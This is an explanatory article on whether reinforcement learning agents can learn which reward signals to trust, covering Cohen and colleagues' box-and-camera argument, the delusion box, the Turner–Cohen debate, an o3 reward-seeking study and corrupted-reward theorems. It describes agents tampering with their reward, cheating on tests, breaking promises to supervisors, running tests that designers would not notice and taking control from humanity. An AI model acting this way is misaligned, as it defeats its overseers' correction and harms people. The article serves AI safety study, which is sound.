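# Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn Which Reward Signals to Trust?

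## How a reward signal tells an agent about its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. The agent has to find out which actions bring the most reward over the long run, partly by trying them, because nobody shows it the right action. Researchers have used the method to build programs that beat people at chess and Go, and companies use it in training chatbots.

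The reward is also the main way designers communicate what they want. To get a clean office, a designer might reward a robot whenever its camera detects no mess. To get a helpful chatbot, they might reward answers that human raters liked. Rewards, ratings and demonstrations of the task are all goal information, meaning observations from which an agent can learn something about what it should achieve. Any of them can be wrong. Cameras fail, raters make mistakes, and an agent that acts in the same world as the camera may be able to interfere with it. Can an agent learn which of these signals to trust? In particular, can it learn whether its goal is something in the world that the reward represents, or the reward number itself?

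### The loop

In an article for The Conversation, AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the subject back to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them, patient after patient, to cure the most people. Choosing a treatment is an action and a cure is a reward. The doctor does not know at first how actions affect rewards, and can learn this only by treating patients, some of whom will get the worse treatment.

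The general version adds a state, meaning the situation the agent is in. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. One step later it receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and finds itself in a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

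$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Textbooks usually treat the reward signal as the definition of the agent's goal. "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent," according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook. Under that convention, an agent can be wrong about how to get reward, but it has no separate goal to be wrong about. The convention is harmless as long as the signal always matches the intended result, but the two can differ even in Thompson's problem. The doctor cares about whether patients are cured, whereas a computer assigning the treatments would receive an entry in each patient's record, which a clerk may have recorded incorrectly. The standard account also places the reward computation outside the agent, on the grounds that it defines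 the task and so must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control. But a program that can write to the patient database might be able to change the entries it receives as reward.

### Habits and plans

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the agent has no access to the environment's rules (which state and reward follow each action). There are two broad ways to deal with this.

Rewards strengthen the habits of a model-free agent, which has no model of its environment. Suppose a maze's exit is worth 10 points. At the last junction, the agent keeps one number for "left" and one for "right", both starting at 0. After each attempt, it moves the number for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward that followed. If right leads straight to the exit, the number for "right" rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and the agent turns right more and more reliably. Neither number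 represents the exit or why it should be worth anything.

A model-based agent learns a world-model, which is a set of hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It uses this model to predict what would probably follow from various courses of action, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If it sees a wall across the right-hand corridor, it can switch to the left at once, whereas the habit-driven agent may have to bump into the wall until its number for "right" has dropped. Designers can write the world-model for chess themselves because the rules fit into a short program. Nobody has such a program for the real world, as Cohen pointed out in a podcast interview (Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), so an agent that acts there has to learn its own.

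The distinction matters because what a reward refers to is a question about how the world works. The two numbers at the junction can't represent an answer, since the agent updates them with whatever reward arrives, regardless of its source. An agent with a world-model can represent competing explanations of where the reward comes from and compare them.

How clean the line is between the two sorts of agent is less certain than the textbooks suggest. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. So a sufficiently general agent may carry a world-model even though its designers never built one in. (The theorem is about predicting the environment. Whether the model also covers the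 origin of the reward is a further question.)

### Weighing hypotheses

The standard way to compare hypotheses is Bayesian updating. Suppose a household robot does not know whether its owner prefers tea or coffee, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It brings tea, and the owner presses a thumbs-up button. The owner presses this button 90% of the time after getting the preferred drink and 30% of the time, out of politeness, after getting the other one.

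Bayes' rule tells the robot to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then to rescale so that the results add up to 1. For tea that is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for coffee 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After rescaling, tea stands at 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If the robot brings tea again the next morning and gets another thumbs-up, the same sum takes it to 0.9. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

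$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(e\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Under this formula, a reward signal changes the robot's belief only if the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If the owner pressed the button equally often after either drink, the robot's belief would still be at 0.5 after a thousand mornings.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) simplifies the problem with a thought experiment in which a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the camera's image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn which actions raise the number, and so will make the world better.

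This set-up makes the designers' task easier than it would be in reality, where no one can measure how good the world is and any attempt to report it would introduce errors of its own. The magic box is included to remove that difficulty and leave only the step of getting its report to the agent.

Cohen said in the interview that telling the agent in words to improve the world could not simply replace the camera, because a sentence is not yet a procedure for choosing actions. Cohen had seen no convincing proposal for turning one into the other, but said it might be possible. Language models do now act on written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards and ratings, which also have to reach the model through something physical, such as a camera, a keyboard or a cable.

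After a long run of rewards, an agent could interpret its goal in more than one way. On the distal reading, the reward equals the number on the box, and the goal is the thing the signal was meant to report. On the proximal reading, the reward equals the number in the camera's image, and the goal is the received signal itself. The names come from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which is (roughly) to explain why the thought of a cow is about the cow and not about the image on the retina, even though the image is closer to the thought in the chain of causes. There are intermediate readings too, for example that the reward equals the number sent down the wire after the program has read the digits, but two are enough to show the difficulty.

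As long as the camera has a clear view, the two readings predict exactly the same rewards. An agent that starts out giving the distal reading 0.8 and the proximal reading 0.2 will therefore still be at 0.8 and 0.2 after a million rewards, for the same reason that a button pressed equally often after tea and coffee teaches the robot nothing. The predictions part company only when something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a different number on it:

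| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward predicted by the distal reading | Reward predicted by the proximal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper with "1.0" in the way | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

An agent could wait for such a case to turn up, or bring one about deliberately as a test.

The same ambiguity arises in an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which designers reward an office cleaning robot for achieving an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it can't see through. Both tricks work if its goal is "no mess detected" (the proximal reading), but neither helps if its goal is a clean floor (the distal reading). If the robot simply mops the floor, its owner can't tell which reading it is following,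 because mopping serves both goals.

### What it means to trust a channel

Amodei and colleagues also mention that the robot might hide when people are around, so that they cannot tell it about new messes. That robot gets information about its goal through two channels, its camera and people's reports. The camera can be dirty or point at the wall, and people can forget to mention a spill or be unable to find the robot. Because the channels fail in different ways, a disagreement between them is informative. If the camera finds no mess and three people complain about one, at least one channel is faulty.

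How the robot should interpret such a disagreement depends on its observation model, which is its assumption about how the true goal produces the signal. Engineers already use observation models for ordinary sensors. A robot with an imperfect range finder can estimate how likely each reading is at each true distance, then use those estimates to infer the distance from a reading. In the same way, a robot can use a reward signal to infer what its designers want.

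The tea robot also had an observation model, the figures of 90% and 30%, and different figures would change what it should infer from a button press. If the owner were blunter and pressed the button after the wrong drink only 10% of the time, one press would raise the probability of tea from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 0.75. If the owner pressed it every morning regardless of the drink, the probability would stay at 0.5. Trusting a channel therefore means assuming that its signals would probably have been different if the truth had been different.

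All this assumes that the robot treats the thumbs-up as evidence, which is not how textbooks conventionally treat a reward. Suppose one robot maximises the number of thumbs-ups, while another maximises the number of mornings on which the owner gets the preferred drink and uses the thumbs-ups only to work out which drink that is. They behave alike in a normal week. If the button jams and registers a thumbs-up every morning whatever the owner does, the first robot gets a perfect score, and repairing the button could only lower it. The second robot loses a source of information, so a repair might be well worth the effort.

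The first robot maximises the sum of the rewards $r_t$ directly. The second assumes an unknown goal $\theta$, keeps a probability $P(\theta\mid r_1,\dots,r_t)$ for each candidate, and picks the actions that do best on average across the candidates. This second form allows for mistaken rewards, and researchers have built a formal theory of such corrupt rewards on it. But it does not by itself resolve the question of the box and the camera. One candidate for $\theta$ can be "the goal is for the signal to be high", and under that candidate no reward is ever mistaken, because the signal always matches its own value. An agent would have to tell apart what Cohen and colleagues call the message and its referent.

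### Three ways of fixing the learning rule

To compare channels, an agent needs a learning rule that can respond to the results. The learning rule is the procedure by which the agent turns information about its goal into beliefs about that goal or into changed behaviour. Some agents have a fixed rule, which new evidence cannot revise, though they may still learn about everything else in the world. An agent can end up with a fixed rule in three ways, which call for different remedies.

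An agent may stop receiving information about its goal. The executor of a will is in this position. Suppose the will says "my books to my niece", and the deceased owned a valuable manuscript. The executor can reread the will and find out more about the manuscript, but cannot ask the deceased whether it counts as a book. If two interpretations fit everything the deceased ever said, both remain open, and the executor has to act without knowing which is right. Similarly, the probabilities a Bayesian agent gives to rival goals do not change after the last piece of goal information arrives.

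An agent may also keep learning about its goal, but only from a permitted source. A juror, for example, may change sides several times as new testimony comes in, but must decide using only the evidence the court admits. Jurors can't visit the scene to check whether a witness could have seen the door. This restriction keeps out rumour and people who would like to influence the verdict, but it also leaves jurors unable to correct an error shared by everything said in court. Similarly, the agent ignores information about its goal from any other source, including observations that would have exposed a fault in the permitted one.

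Finally, the agent may keep receiving information, from any source, but always interpret it in the same way. A waiter with a fixed observation model asks every table how the food is, hears "lovely, thanks", and believes it each time, even though the plates go back to the kitchen half full. A waiter who could revise that model might begin to suspect that "lovely, thanks" is just what people say to waiters.

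The jammed button shows how badly a fixed reading can go wrong. Suppose the robot brings tea ten mornings in a row, the button registers ten thumbs-ups, and the robot keeps its figures of 90% and 30% throughout. Each thumbs-up triples the odds in favour of tea, so after ten of them the odds are 59,049 to 1. The robot is almost certain that its owner prefers tea, even though the button gave it no information. If the robot instead starts with a 10% chance that the button is jammed, then after the same ten mornings it puts the chance of a jam at about 39% and the chance that its owner prefers tea at 81%. The chance for tea is down from 87% after four mornings because a long unbroken run of thumbs-ups is also evidence that the button is jammed.

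## An idealised agent that tests what its reward means

An agent that has only ever had a clear view of the box has no evidence on whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test this by making the two numbers differ and seeing which one it received as its reward. It would find that the reward matched the camera's number and settle on that number as its goal. It would then do best by controlling what the camera sees and keeping everyone else away from the camera.

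In an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022), Cohen explains "sufficiently advanced" as capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect an AI of human-level ability to be dangerous in this way, except by helping to build more advanced ones. Experiments on weaker systems can't settle the matter directly, so the argument is best examined through its six assumptions. Four of them support the claim that the agent would run the test, and the other two support the claim that the test's result would lead to disaster.

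### Why the agent would run the test

The agent has to think of both readings before it can compare them. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is a program that talks to a depressed patient. A human therapist forms hypotheses about what is causing the depression and what might relieve it, and it is hard to see how a program could do better without doing the same. Under this assumption, the agent can see that the reward might come from the camera's image if a person can.

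They also assume that the agent plans rationally when it is unsure and understands what it would gain and lose by learning. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said testing would be pointless if one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cared only about its next five rewards. Testing is rational if the hypotheses are comparably plausible, the agent cares about rewards far into the future, and the test sacrifices little reward. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent must behave like this (he has designed a pessimistic one that does not), but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

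Another assumption is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal reading, where an inductive bias is a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The agent can still favour the distal reading. Finally, the agent must lose little by testing, whichever reading is right, because it does not know which one is and has to consider what it would lose under each.

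The agent therefore puts a sheet of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera, and waits for its reward.

### Why the camera always wins

When the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1.0, the agent receives a reward of 1.0, but the distal reading predicted 0.4. If the distal reading assigned zero probability to a reward of 1.0, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of that reading to zero, however high it was before. A less strict version might allow a 1% chance that the program misreads the digits as 1.0. An agent that initially gave this version a probability of 0.9 would lower it to about 0.08 after one test and below 0.001 after two.

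The designers wired the reward to the camera, so when the sheet of paper changes the number the camera sees but not the number on the box, the reward follows the camera. The agent could also run the reverse test by taping a photograph of the box over the lens and then letting the number on the box change. The reward would stay the same, which would support the same conclusion. The experiment correctly shows which number reaches the agent, but the designers wanted the agent to care about the number on the box.

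According to Cohen and colleagues, "no observation can refute" the idea that the goal is the sending of the reward itself, whatever experiment the agent runs. Anything the agent learns about its goal has to reach it by some physical route, and the evidence is always consistent with a proximal reading, in which the goal is whatever arrives by that route.

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this also requires a signal. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, a more complicated version of the proximal reading still fits all the data, in which the goal is the camera's number except while someone is pressing the button. Cohen thought it worth finding out whether designers could make this reading so complicated that an agent would no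 longer consider it.

Ordinary mistakes can provide some of the same evidence as the test, without any experiment. Cohen's essay considers a program that learns what "true" means from statements that people have labelled true or false. The label might track whether the statement is true, whether a person would judge it true, or whether someone presses a certain key. When a labeller believes a false statement and marks it true, the label still matches the person's judgement and the key press, but not the truth. Glare on the camera's lens would have the same effect as the sheet of paper. An agent in a world with imperfect channels may therefore collect evidence against the distal reading during its ordinary activity.

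The argument so far treats the two readings as world-models that predict the reward the agent will receive. In another version of the distal reading, the goal is the number on the box and the camera is a fallible instrument for reading it. This version and the proximal reading both predict a reward of 1.0 when the paper is in front of the camera, so the experiment can't distinguish between them and the agent needs other grounds for choosing.

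### What the test is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when a rational agent would test what its reward means. The agent gives the proximal reading a probability of 0.1. Honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step under both readings. Tampering with the camera's view earns 1 per step if the proximal reading is right and 0 if the distal reading is right. To test which reading is right, the agent tampers for one step and looks at the reward.

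Over 1,000 steps, honest work alone brings in 800. If the agent tests and the proximal reading turns out to be right, it carries on tampering and collects 1,000. If the distal reading is right, it gets nothing for the step it spent on the test and goes back to work for the other 999, which brings in 799.2. The expected total is

$$0.1\times 1000+0.9\times 799.2=819.28.$$

So testing adds 19.28 to the agent's expected total reward, even though the agent is 90% sure that the test won't help. The agent risks one step's reward for a chance to get 0.2 more on every remaining step.

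The agent can gain more from testing when more steps are left, while the amount it risks stays the same. Over $N$ steps it expects $0.82N-0.72$ if it tests and $0.8N$ if it doesn't, so testing is better only when $N$ is greater than 36.

| Steps that count | Honest work only | Test, then do what pays | Tamper throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7.48 | 1 |
| 36 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 81.28 | 10 |
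| 1,000 | 800 | 819.28 | 100 |

A short-sighted agent that counts only its next ten rewards would therefore leave the camera alone, though it is no more honest or less intelligent than the others. With these numbers, an agent that discounts future rewards tests only if its discount factor $\gamma$ is above 35/36, or about 0.972. An agent with a factor of 0.97 never tests, while one with 0.98 tests at once, though the two might look identical until then.

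How short-sighted is short enough depends on everything else in the example. If $p$ is the probability of the proximal reading and $h$ is the reward for honest work, testing pays when

$$N>\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 36 steps to 4. If $p$ stays at 0.1 but honest work earns 0.99 instead of 0.8, the threshold rises to 891 steps, because an agent that already gets nearly full reward has little to gain by tampering.

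The threshold also depends on the agent losing reward when it tests. Suppose the agent can hold up the paper for a moment without interrupting its work, so that the distal reading still predicts 0.8 for that step. Then the agent loses nothing by testing, and the test is worthwhile at any horizon. Cohen said in the interview that short-sightedness generally undermines the assumption that an agent gives up little by testing, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. If the agent gives up nothing, short-sightedness no longer deters it from testing, though a short-sighted agent would still have little time to exploit what it learned.

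### From tampering to taking control

According to Cohen, propping up a sheet of paper marked "1.0" and leaving it there would be a poor long-term strategy for an agent that has adopted the proximal reading, because the designers would notice and switch the agent off. One of the interviewers wondered whether the agent would find it easier to edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that it would still need to stop people from turning off the computer.

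The remaining two assumptions concern whether the agent could do so. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve something if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument ruling it out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at a winnable game. Here the game is a contest with humanity over energy and infrastructure. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argued that an agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk of something damaging its camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human, and so would leave none for people to live on.

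These last two assumptions are about power and have little to do with learning. Someone who rejects them could still accept that the agent would run the test and tamper with its reward if it got the chance.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had already analysed agents that control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to turn any observation into any other. They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

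A reinforcement learning agent with such a box would program it to output a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau showed that if the agent earns an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will do this once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For $\bar r = 0.8$, that threshold is about 83%. An agent whose goal was to bring about certain observations would also use the box, as would one rewarded for predicting its observations correctly, since it could feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment would avoid constant use of the box, because fake observations would teach it nothing about the world outside.

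Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement learning agent's success as the number it receives, which builds in the proximal reading of reward. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that gives the distal reading a reasonable initial probability, perhaps a much higher one than it gives the proximal reading, and argue that it would still come to act on the proximal reading.

### Do trained agents aim at reward at all?

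Both analyses are about agents that plan to obtain reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't generally produce such agents. Turner used "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both.

Turner's argument starts from what reward does in training, which is to change the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot's internal processing at that moment is probably about trash (recognising it, picking it up, dropping it in the bin), so the button strengthens those routines. Later the robot finds out that the button exists and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again and less inclined to collect trash. A robot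 whose decisions come from routines for collecting trash has no reason to want that change.

Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not make that their overriding aim.

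In the terms of the box and camera example, Turner's robot has something like the distal reading and never seriously considers the other one. Cohen agrees, and said in the interview that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. He and Turner disagree about why a very capable agent would be so convinced when its experience fits another explanation equally well.

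Cohen's counterexample is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. During the first attempts it can't know what the game rewards, so it has to treat the score as evidence, try things out, and then do whatever raises the score. That is deliberate pursuit of reward, and an agent that does well in a wide range of environments must be capable of it. Cohen adds that an agent with such an effective strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere. This last step is less certain than the rest, because people who work hard for points in a game don't usually approach the rest of their lives that way, and an agent might likewise keep the strategy for settings that resemble games.

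Turner and Cohen also disagree about what human behaviour shows about artificial agents. Turner argues that people learn their values largely through the brain's reward system and mostly don't try to seize control of it, which suggests that artificial agents need not either. Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many human drives are inborn, such as attraction to other people, which arises before anyone has been rewarded for acting on it. People with such goals have no particular reason to pursue reward at all costs, so their restraint is poor evidence about an agent that gets all its goals from reward.

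The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour it. This holds unless the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. For example, if raters approve a few wrong answers because they sound confident, a model that aims at approval can score higher than one that aims at correctness. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that training only strengthens what an agent tries. An agent that came to care about the task early on, and then understood its situation, might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

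The two sides disagree less about the idealised agent than the titles of their essays suggest. Turner accepted that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but thought this had no practical relevance because real training does not tend towards AIXI. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen successful behaviour directly. That excludes agents like the one Cohen and colleagues describe, which plans with a world-model to maximise predicted reward. The two sides still disagree about whether training will produce such agents.

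Language models have changed the argument somewhat, because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner conceded that he had overlooked this. If a model already has the concept of reward, it may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training. Models that cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code don't change his mind, since a model can learn to do that without pursuing reward itself. A model that wrote about "getting reward" in its reasoning wouldn't settle the question either, because the phrase might simply mean doing well.

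Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided that ambiguity in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader (the automated process that scores its work in training) and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

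The researchers applied this method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

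The model's honesty late in training depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, much more than it had earlier. On tests of programming style, the model also sided increasingly with the grader, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained models ignore where their reward comes from.

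But the result is far from showing that the model would act like the agent with the sheet of paper. "What the grader rewards" is an interpretation that lies between the developers' intention and the reward number itself, and the promise-keeping task gave the model no way to get that number without finishing the work. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

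### A bias towards the simpler reading

Cohen accepts that some agents would dismiss the proximal reading as too complicated. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "the world is a chessboard, and reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that sensibly weighed whether learning was worth the effort would spend no time on the alternative.

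A bias against the proximal reading can work without ruling it out altogether, as long as the bias is large enough for the agent's horizon. In AIXI, each extra bit in the program that expresses a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's starting weight. If the proximal reading takes 10 more bits than the distal one, the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 36 steps to 4,096. With 30 extra bits, the threshold rises to about 4.3 billion steps, or 136 years at one step per second.

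Cohen doubts that useful agents would have such a bias. An agent that works in the real world has to know about cameras and computers anyway, so a model in which reward comes from the camera's image instead of the box would need little extra description. Designers could try to keep agents in small artificial worlds, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. But people have to pick out the small problems whose solutions will be useful outside, and an agent advanced enough to be dangerous could do that better than they can, so its operators would have little incentive to confine it. Cohen also expects many developers to start from ready-made models of the world, much as they now start from pre-trained language models.

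He also argues, more generally, that an agent that dismissed the proximal reading without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, which would make it less capable. That seems right for a crude bias towards simplicity. It is less convincing for a bias that designers aim at this one hypothesis, since a person can refuse to consider one idea and still be open-minded about everything else.

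### When the test costs too much

Another obstacle for the chess program is that it can only move pieces. To find out whether reward can come from anything besides winning, it would have to influence someone outside the game, perhaps by spelling out a message in pawn moves. An agent that does useful work in the world has far more options. Cohen argues that anyone who says such an agent would have to give up a lot to run the test is claiming that none of its possible actions would test this while giving up only a little, and that this claim needs support.

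That puts the burden of proof on the optimist, but it doesn't show that the agent can run a test without risking much reward. Suppose that in the earlier example the designers might notice the test and switch the agent off for good, leaving it with no further reward. Over 1,000 steps, a chance of about 2.4% is enough to make testing not worthwhile. The threshold never rises above 2.44%, however many steps remain, because an agent with a longer future also has more to lose. Good surveillance might therefore deter even a very far-sighted agent, unless it could find a test that nobody would notice, such as putting a speck of dirt on the lens. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent could usually find one.

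### Cohen's odds

In the essay, Cohen gave, for each assumption, his probability that it fails in at least a given share of very advanced agents. He assumed that at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately made the numbers optimistic, so his own estimates of failure may be lower.

| Assumption | Fails in at least this share of agents | Cohen's probability |
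|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person | 5% | 10% |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| It has no large bias against the proximal reading | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| The test is cheap under both readings | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| What nobody can rule out in theory is probably possible | 10% | 15% |
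| It can beat a weaker opponent if the game is winnable | 1% | 5% |

Of the six assumptions, Cohen is most willing to doubt the three about whether the agent will want to run the test. One reason is that developers already train some models to stay close to imitations of human behaviour, which could stop them from experimenting rationally, though nobody intended it as a safeguard. However, a single dangerous agent for which all six assumptions hold would be enough for catastrophe, and Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every dangerous agent would break at least one. After adding the chances of rescue by other means, such as well-enforced laws, he puts the chance of survival at 61% at most. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and no one has the data to calculate them.

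In an appendix to the essay, Cohen admitted that the original paper's fourth assumption, which is about the cost of a test, takes for granted that a test exists. He had since thought of an agent that stops seeing its rewards and knows that it has. The agent still tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but it cannot test the two readings against each other because they will never again predict different observations. Cohen defended the original wording on the technicality that people commonly treat the cost of something that doesn't exist as infinite, so the test is not cheap and the assumption fails for this agent. He acknowledged that it would have been clearer to assume separately that a test exists and that it is cheap.

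The distinction matters to anyone designing an agent, because a longer horizon helps only if a test exists. If the test in the earlier example took 100 steps instead of one, the agent would run it whenever it had more than 3,600 steps left.

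## Theorems on learning the true reward from unreliable signals

An agent that treats its reward as evidence about its goal can regard the camera as a fallible way of reading the box, but it still has to find out which of its rewards are misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that the agent can't do this without some assumption about the errors, and that knowing the errors are rare may not be enough. The agent has a much better chance if it can learn about one situation while it is in another.

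### True reward and observed reward

In their model the world has a finite number of states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. The agent never sees this number. It sees the observed reward

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ turns the true reward in state $s$ into the observed one. With a working sensor, $C_s$ leaves the number unchanged. But a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it receives a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. A real example comes from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, losing every race. The model treats sensor faults, badly designed scores and deliberate reward tampering alike: in each case, the agent can reach a state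 where the two numbers differ.

Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise, which averages out. In one case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tests score a group of a model's answers, and with probability $p$ an error reverses every score in the group. The average learning signal is then $1-2p$ times the correct one, so at $p=0.2$ the model still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the strength. This holds for that kind of error, not for faulty checkers in general. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) allows an adversary to corrupt rewards, but chance decides at each step whether the agent gets a genuine one, so every state yields genuine rewards some of the time. The shower never yields genuine rewards, so the robot learns nothing more by standing in it for longer.

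Missing rewards are also easier to deal with than false ones. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden, for instance because a supervisor has gone home, but are never wrong. If the agent can never observe the reward for some action, it can't be sure of finding the best policy. But after trying long enough to observe that reward, it can recognize that the reward is missing and assume the worst about the action. The robot in the shower sees a false reward rather than a missing one, so it has no such sign that something is wrong.

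Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy that knows the environment. If $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in world $\mu$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}G_t(\mu,\pi')-G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so the analysis uses worst-case regret, which is the largest regret the policy would have in any world the agent has to allow for.

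### Every world has a mirror image

The no-free-lunch theorem covers an agent that knows nothing about how its observed rewards relate to the true ones, so every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Whatever policy such an agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state has true reward $\dot R(s)$ in the original world, give it true reward $1-\dot R(s)$ in the mirror world. Then choose a corruption function for the mirror world that first undoes this reversal and afterwards does whatever the original one did:

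$$C_s^-(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

The observed reward in the mirror world is $C_s(1-(1-\dot R(s)))=C_s(\dot R(s))$, as in the original. An agent can base its actions only on what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds.

In every state the two true rewards add up to 1. If the agent collects $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it therefore collects $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The policy that does worst there does best in the mirror world, where it collects $t-m$. So the agent's regret is $M-G$ in the original world and

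$$(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$$

in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$ whatever $G$ is, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. To finish the proof, pick the original world in which $M-m$ is largest, since that difference is the largest regret any policy can have.

For example, suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower, and its sensor shows 1 for both. Baking might have a true reward of 1 and showering 0, or the other way round. A robot that bakes for 70 steps has a regret of 30 in the first case and 70 in the second. It does best by splitting its time equally, which gives a regret of 50 in both cases. Choosing between the two activities by tossing a coin would give the same regret on average.

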